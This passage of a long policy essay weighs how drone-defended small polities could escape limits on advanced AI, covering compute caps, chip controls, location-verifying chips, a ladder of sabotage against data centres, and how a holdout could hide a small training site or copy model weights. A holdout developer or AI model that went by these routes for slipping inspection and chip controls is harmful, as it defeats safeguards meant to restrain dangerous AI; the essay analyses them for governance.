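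The technicians would gain influence too. If 1,700 people can defend the region, a few hundred of them could probably switch the defence off, and a few hundred people can agree on a plan much more easily than 200,000 conscripts can. The rulers of medieval Egypt relied on Mamluks, slave soldiers trained from boyhood, until the Mamluks killed the sultan in 1250 and took power.

The region might also start wars more readily. Kant expected republics to give citizens political rights in return for military service and to replace standing armies with militias. Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016) connect his argument with an experiment by Horowitz and Levendusky, who found that conscription reduces support for war. If that is right, voters whose children will never serve have less reason to stop a government that wants a neighbour's land.

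### Citizens, rulers and contractors

If residents owned the drones themselves, through village militias or cooperatives, no government could easily use the machines against them, and a district that objected to a policy could refuse to take part in the defence. But this would protect only the owners, and for a minority that would prefer to stay in the old state, armed militias from the majority could be more dangerous than a police force bound by law. Buterin accepts that where central power is weak, local strongmen have room to steal and oppress.

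He also met a related difficulty in a much safer setting, a scheme for funding software projects. He proposed letting users pay to take money away from projects they considered harmful, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that communities find it much harder to punish together than to reward together, which is why even very democratic organisations often leave decisions about punishment to a central board. This difficulty matters for a militia with drones because its main decision is whom to attack.

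If a ruling group controlled the drones instead, command would be simple, and the region would come closest to Weber's definition of a state. Residents would have to rely on the group behaving well or on elections that it could not ignore. Buterin fears that a political elite of 500 could control a whole country with the tools that let a company with 500 employees serve a hundred million customers. He points out that Russia has let protests go ahead, identified the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and arrested them later.

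Being small would make this worse. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to explain why even despots used to leave people in remote places some freedom. In a region 140 kilometres across with its capital in the middle, hardly anyone would live more than 100 kilometres from the ruler.

A ruling group could also use the border defence against its own population. Buterin counts the opening of the Berlin Wall among the times when it mattered that a human being had to carry out the orders. On 9 November 1989, a border officer without clear instructions opened a crossing to the crowd in front of him. An autonomous drone ordered to stop everything that moves in a strip of land would have stopped that crowd from leaving, just as it would stop people from entering.

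The region could also hire others to defend it. Small, rich states used to do this often. About half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers were foreigners during its long war with Spain, and Onorato and colleagues cite an estimate that foreigners made up more than four fifths of Swedish forces in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. Hiring foreigners let both countries field armies as large as their much bigger enemies did. The Dutch remained in charge because their provinces raised the money and could stop paying.

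How much control residents have over a defense contractor depends heavily on who pays it. If residents pay through their taxes and could hire another contractor, they keep some control, although a contractor that owns the software could still switch the weapons off. If a patron pays, residents have no payment to withhold, and the contractor could end up governing them for the patron's benefit, as the Hudson's Bay Company did for Britain. Foreign crews may also be more willing than local ones to fire on a crowd.

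Residents probably have the most power to object when citizens own the weapons, provided that minorities have a share. They have less under a hired force paid from local taxes, and least under a ruling group with its own loyal technicians, unless courts and elections already restrain that group. The safest arrangement is probably a mixture, with crews from every district under an elected command that depends on local taxes. It would be slower to act, which is a serious weakness when an enemy can launch a thousand drones in one night.

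Syria's Kurdish-led administration lost two provinces partly because local Arab fighters changed sides. The loss was a disaster for the administration, but it gave people who did not want to live under it a way out. If machines had held those provinces, the fighters' defection would have had much less effect.

### Would people simply leave?

Supporters of many small polities reply that if there were hundreds, residents could leave the bad ones, and rulers who wanted taxpayers would have to treat them well. Buterin considers it ideal when trade is easy but invasion is difficult, as he thinks they are for Switzerland and island states.

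Medieval Europe gives this reply some support. In many German towns, a serf who had lived there for a year and a day became free of his lord, so a harsh lord could lose his workers to the nearest town. But rulers who are short of people can also keep them by force. The rice kingdoms Scott describes raided for slaves, and in much of eastern Europe lords bound peasants to the land and returned one another's runaways. Having many rulers helps residents only if some of them accept newcomers and refuse to send them back.

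Competition between polities for residents would not protect everyone equally. Drone engineers could move almost anywhere, so rulers would treat them well. A farmer whose wealth is in his land, or a pensioner whom no other polity wants, could not credibly threaten to leave. Where machines do the fighting, a ruler would also lose very little if a poor resident left, since that person would have paid little tax and would never have served as a soldier.

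Drones would make it harder to move. A kill zone endangers anyone who crosses it, whereas mountains slow an army but leave passes for travellers. After Operation Spider Web, any polity that feared its neighbours would also have reason to search every lorry and distrust every stranger. Neighbours could agree to keep safe crossings open, but they would be least likely to do so during a war, when many residents would most want to leave.

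## What follows for governing advanced AI

Most rules on advanced AI assume that a government can inspect data centres and punish owners who break the rules. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, the specialised chips and computing time used to train and run AI models, and that an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would also shift compute away from making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by a year. If some territory hosted an AI company and kept the auditors out, the plan would achieve the full year's delay only if that company was at least a year behind the others.

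### How much one holdout can spoil

Hammond imagines an extreme holdout in the third essay of *AI and Leviathan*. In his scenario, by about 2045, Solano County in California has become a free city of very rich engineers with a fusion-powered supercomputer. They have just finished training a superintelligent AI, far better than people at almost everything. They know that turning it on could be catastrophic, but they want to do it anyway, and nobody is left to stop them. The United States has largely stopped governing that part of the country, so the city never has to defeat the American army.

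How much damage a holdout does depends on the rule it breaks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments agree to let nobody publish the weights of an AI with the skills of an expert virologist. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. One release anywhere would defeat that rule for good, because people would keep copying the file. A holdout does less damage to a rule that only slows progress, because it would have to catch up with the leading developers to defeat it.

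People who hope for many centres of power fear that one government or company will write rules nobody can escape. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state that alone possessed superintelligence might build an "unshakable totalitarian regime". If small polities could keep armies out, there would be places where its critics could live and its competitors could work. Buterin's d/acc has a similar aim. But drones would protect such places only as long as the leading state's AI did not design better weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues list next-generation drones among the possibilities. A region with plenty of drones but no advanced AI would also do little to restrain anyone else's AI.

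Taiwan is the small polity whose survival matters most to AI, and a much better reason than any breakaway region to hope that cheap autonomous weapons can protect small polities. It has about 23 million people, China claims it, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. According to *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC accounts for 65 percent of the world's foundry output, meaning chips made for other firms. If cheap autonomous weapons help Taiwan hold out, they also keep most of TSMC's factories out of Beijing's control, though the war could still wreck them.

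Breakaway regions defended by drones would also be a small part of the problem of enforcing limits on AI, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute and no one can send inspectors into either without its consent. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development largely for this reason. They expect armies to want the same abilities that would trigger a halt, and each side to carry on for fear that the other is working in secret.

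### Cutting off the chips

A government can stop selling chips to a territory without conquering it. According to Weymouth, Nvidia supplies 92 percent of the graphics processors in data centres, so a few governments and companies could refuse supply to nearly anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and keep them from terrorists and "small pariah states". Under their proposal, sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, officials would visit to check that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove they had destroyed old ones.

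North Korea shows how such controls can fail. It left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, despite being poor and under heavy pressure. It could mine its own uranium, whereas no small polity can make advanced AI chips by itself, and even China has struggled to match Nvidia's. But chips are easier to smuggle than uranium, because ordinary companies buy them in huge numbers and a buyer in a third country can pass them on.

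Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that chips verify their own location. A chip could estimate its position from the time signals take to reach it from several known points, and shut down if it had crossed a border. The estimate would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify most countries. It would work badly for a newly seceded region 140 kilometres across, because it might not distinguish the region from the state around it. Their other proposal, chips that need their authorization renewed periodically, suits this case better, since a holdout's chips would stop working when the authorization expired. Governments would have to build this in before the region left, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it would reduce smuggling without ending it.

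A small polity also needs drone parts, which gives its suppliers leverage over its AI policy. The hypothetical region of two million people needs about 900,000 drones a year, so it could hardly keep an AI laboratory open if China, as its parts supplier, wanted it closed.

A small polity that depends on a patron state might well host banned AI research if the patron wanted it to. A state that had signed a limit on AI could place the research in a client territory and deny any control over it, much as Al-Ali says states now do with drone strikes. Punishing the territory would then achieve little unless other governments were also willing to confront the patron.

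### Striking the data centre

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers already deter one another from racing to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals can sabotage the project. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

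- spying on the developers
- secretly degrading the training, so that the finished model disappoints
- openly attacking the data centre or its power supply by computer
- bombing it
- threatening things that have nothing to do with AI

None of these steps requires taking ground, so a kill zone around a small polity would not prevent them. Burying the site would not be practical either. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, while the imagined region's yearly income is $20 billion.

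Cheap interceptors might stop most drones, but a polity with one important site could lose it to the few that get through. In the earlier example, about 16 of 1,000 attack drones got through even though the region sent six interceptors after each. A large state could instead use missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles.

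The target could hit back, however. North Korea's artillery could devastate Seoul, which was one reason other countries did not bomb its nuclear sites. A polity could make a similar threat against a neighbour's cities or data centres with a thousand Shaheds, costing $50 million or less. Hendrycks and colleagues write mainly about superpowers and assume that chip controls can keep rogue regimes out of the contest. That assumption is weaker if cheap long-range drones let many more governments and armed groups attack an AI project.

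People who hope for many centres of power might welcome this, because it would let small polities block a superpower's attempt to dominate them. But they would be relying on everyone with that power to tell a dangerous training run from a data centre that answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues already worry that superpowers will confuse the two, and propose inspections to help them avoid it. An armed group with a few hundred drones would have no inspectors and might not care about the difference.

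Sabotage also tends to delay a project without ending it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a bomb in secret. Stuxnet, the computer worm to which Hendrycks and colleagues compare their covert step, damaged Iran's centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium. A holdout that lost a large data centre would probably try to spread its chips among smaller buildings. How well that worked would depend on how much compute it needed.

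### How long a limit lasts when models need less compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (additions or multiplications) to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips a hundred days. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost roughly $870 million, a little over 4 percent of the imagined region's yearly income. With cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, which a region of two million people could easily supply. The largest AI companies build sites that use many times as much power, but a holdout would not need one to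 train a model of this kind.

The amount is also falling. Bullock and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in two years, drawing 5 megawatts. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily spot an undeclared data centre. That is probably true of a site that uses as much power as a city, but a 5-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary commercial building.

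The same estimate gives a rough idea of how long a limit could last. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes *M* operations today and that a holdout can manage *H* without anybody noticing. If progress in methods continues, the holdout catches up after

8 months × log₂(*M*/*H*)

Let *H* be 10²⁵, or about 2,900 H100s for a hundred days.

| Operations a dangerous model takes today | How many times more than the holdout has | Time until the holdout can train one |
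|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10 | 2.2 years |
| 10²⁷ | 100 | 4.4 years |
| 10²⁸ | 1,000 | 6.6 years |

So overestimating the compute by a factor of ten reduces the warning by a little over two years. Better chips would shorten all three periods, unless controls kept them from the holdout. A limit that slowed research into better methods would lengthen the periods.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew the gloomy conclusion a day after Anthropic's disclosure. Plan A, one of the longer-lasting regimes that Larsen and Dean would like to follow their own, would make advances in training methods public on the grounds that inspectors would be watching every data centre large enough to exploit them. If 10²⁶ operations or fewer are enough, unwatched data centres may soon qualify, or may already. Somebody replied that covert projects must be easier than Plan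 A's designers had assumed, so that a pause could not last as long.

Another reply, from Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. Kaplan's figure covers most of Anthropic's models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guessed that one of them might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that matching it with the newest methods would still take about 10²⁶. These are outsiders' guesses, but the distinction between the strongest models and the rest is sound, because a limit is aimed at the most dangerous ones.

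A developer also needs more than the compute for one training run. The example company Larsen and Dean use to illustrate their disclosures uses 64 percent of its compute for research into more capable models, and much of that would go to experiments. A holdout could avoid the experiments only by copying what others had learned, and it would still need people who knew how to apply that knowledge.

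Copying a finished model would be far cheaper than training one. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies could protect their models' weights from terrorists but not from the most capable states, and some developers publish theirs. A holdout with a copy needs only enough chips to run it, and the price of running AI has fallen faster than almost any price on record. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

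A holdout wouldn't get the whole saving. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new level of ability, so part of the early price drop may be the loss of that premium. After two years, the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year. They also find that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of compute, which implies that compute gets only about 1.5 times cheaper a year. Most of the saving therefore comes from better models, better software and competition between sellers. A holdout with old chips could get some of that saving if it could obtain the newer models.

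Chip controls should therefore work much better against a holdout that wants to train the most advanced AI than against one that wants to run a slightly older model for its army or police, though they still limit how many copies it can run at once. A superintelligence that needed 10²⁸ operations to train would be far out of a small polity's reach this year, so the polity's neighbours should worry sooner about it running a model that was the best in the world two years ago.

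Companies are also looking for limits that do not depend on compute, and these would be harder to check from outside. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies promise not to pass a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that this loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code. Governments can find a power station by satellite, but only the developer can measure loss, so if they adopted such a limit they would learn almost nothing about a territory that refused them entry.

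### Blocs that control the inputs

Weymouth argues that governments are dealing with the power of AI companies by forming blocs with them. Members pool chips, money, energy and market access, and shut others out. Earlier American rules restricted the United Arab Emirates' access to chips, but it gained access to Nvidia's best ones by adopting American security standards, offering to pay for infrastructure and supplying cheap energy. The deal includes a very large computing campus in Abu Dhabi, which American cloud companies will run with the Emirati firm G42.

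The Emirates became important in AI by accepting another state's conditions. This is a more promising route for a small polity than defying everyone, though a breakaway region would seldom have the Emirates' money or gas. Such a partnership doesn't protect the small partner from attack, as Iran's drones showed. Weymouth expects a hierarchy in which a few states and firms control the most advanced AI and the rest have "more limited sovereignty". This is a serious problem for people who hope that many small polities would prevent rule through AI, because a polity can govern itself in every other respect and still rent its AI from one of two blocs.

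Rivalry between the blocs leaves room for holdouts. China has built 97 cloud computing zones in 37 partner countries, by one count that Weymouth cites, and states can belong to several blocs at once. A territory that Washington cuts off could ask Beijing for computing time, so an embargo would probably have to include both countries. They might agree to one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Washington has worked with Moscow and Beijing before to control weapons of mass destruction, because doing so made Americans safer.

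### States that can't compel their own citizens

A territory can escape inspection without any drones if its own government stops working. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Bullock and colleagues think that AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all tasks could push a country out of this corridor on either side. A state that used such AI for surveillance and control could become a "despotic Leviathan". If companies and private groups gained more from it than the state did, people might stop looking to the state for protection, leaving an "absent Leviathan".

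Bullock and colleagues trace both dangers to the same three changes. Software takes over decisions that officials used to make case by case, agencies reorganise themselves around large computer systems, and citizens' ways of telling the government what they think, such as complaints and consultations, also change. Whether these changes strengthen a state depends on whether it can act on what it learns. In one trial they describe, a tax department tested software that identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. A government with the same problem could know which warehouse held the banned computers and still fail to close it.

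Hammond's free city is an example of the absent case. His scenario suggests that a recognised country with weak courts and officials may be as good a home for banned AI work as a rebel territory, and usually a better one, because it can import chips legally, its airports are open, and companies can sign contracts there. Helping such governments enforce their own laws may do more to prevent holdouts than any restriction on drones.

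The controls used to govern AI could also enable despotism, because a state that could track every chip and inspect every data centre on its territory would be well equipped to watch everyone who used them. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-protecting technology and institutions in which people keep real oversight of what AI decides. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a data centre and report only whether it was breaking the rules, so that the inspecting government learned nothing else. They call this speculative, but it would make inspection easier for a small polity to accept.

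### What to do under each view

The table compares five choices under the three views of cheap autonomous weapons.

| Choice | They help small polities hold out | They strengthen large states | Weapons seldom settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control AI chips | More important, since force is less available | Useful, but hands more power to the states that run the controls | About as important as now |
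| Inspect data centres | Small polities must agree, so others must offer something | Large states can insist, except with each other | Depends on patrons and alliances |
| Sabotage banned projects | Possible, with a greater risk of retaliation | Easy against small polities, so tempting to overuse | Buys time |
| Spread interceptors and sensors | Protects polities that already have a chance | Gives small polities some protection against raids | Saves lives, with little effect on borders |
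| Spread weapons that choose human targets | Strengthens rulers against their own residents | Removes a ruler's need for willing soldiers | Helps armies that already fight well |

Chip controls and negotiated inspection make sense under all three views, because neither depends on whether an army could get in. The views differ more on which other risks matter.

If drones help small polities survive, governments should bargain with new ones before an AI company settles there. The obvious offer is recognition in return for accepting inspectors, because breakaway regions badly want recognition and have not gained it by using drones. A new state's leaders would probably bring up Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Money, trade or air defence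 that arrived every month would convince these leaders more than a promise.

If drones mainly strengthen large states, holdouts matter less and the states that run the controls matter more. States that can use a licence system to disable a pariah's chips can also use it against an ally that votes against them. Small countries could insist on a share in running the system, perhaps by having inspectors from several countries confirm a violation before any chips are disabled. Taiwan would have some leverage to demand this, as would the Netherlands, home to ASML, a company essential to advanced chipmaking, but most small countries would have none.

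If the sceptics are right, a territory's ability to resist inspection will depend on its patrons and politics, and diplomats should focus on the patrons. The problem would then be much like that of enforcing arms embargoes, which several countries have broken in Sudan.

Whether to spread defensive autonomous systems depends partly on what counts as defensive. An interceptor drone that can hit only other drones is of little use for taking a province or controlling a crowd. A machine that attacks anyone in a border strip can keep out invaders, but it can also stop residents from leaving. The case for sharing interceptors, sensors and their software is therefore fairly strong under all three views. The case for sharing weapons that select human targets is weak, even for people who want small polities to survive. Such weapons would be hard to restrict because governments can copy software more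 easily than drones, but suppliers could at least refuse to provide or maintain them.

Interceptors conflict with deterrence by sabotage. MAIM works only if data centres remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify theirs. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences for fear that a protected side might strike first. Making defence cheap everywhere would undermine the threat that is supposed to restrain the most dangerous AI projects. Governments could try to protect cities and power stations while leaving the largest training sites exposed, but in a territory 40 kilometres across, the same interceptors would probably cover all of them.
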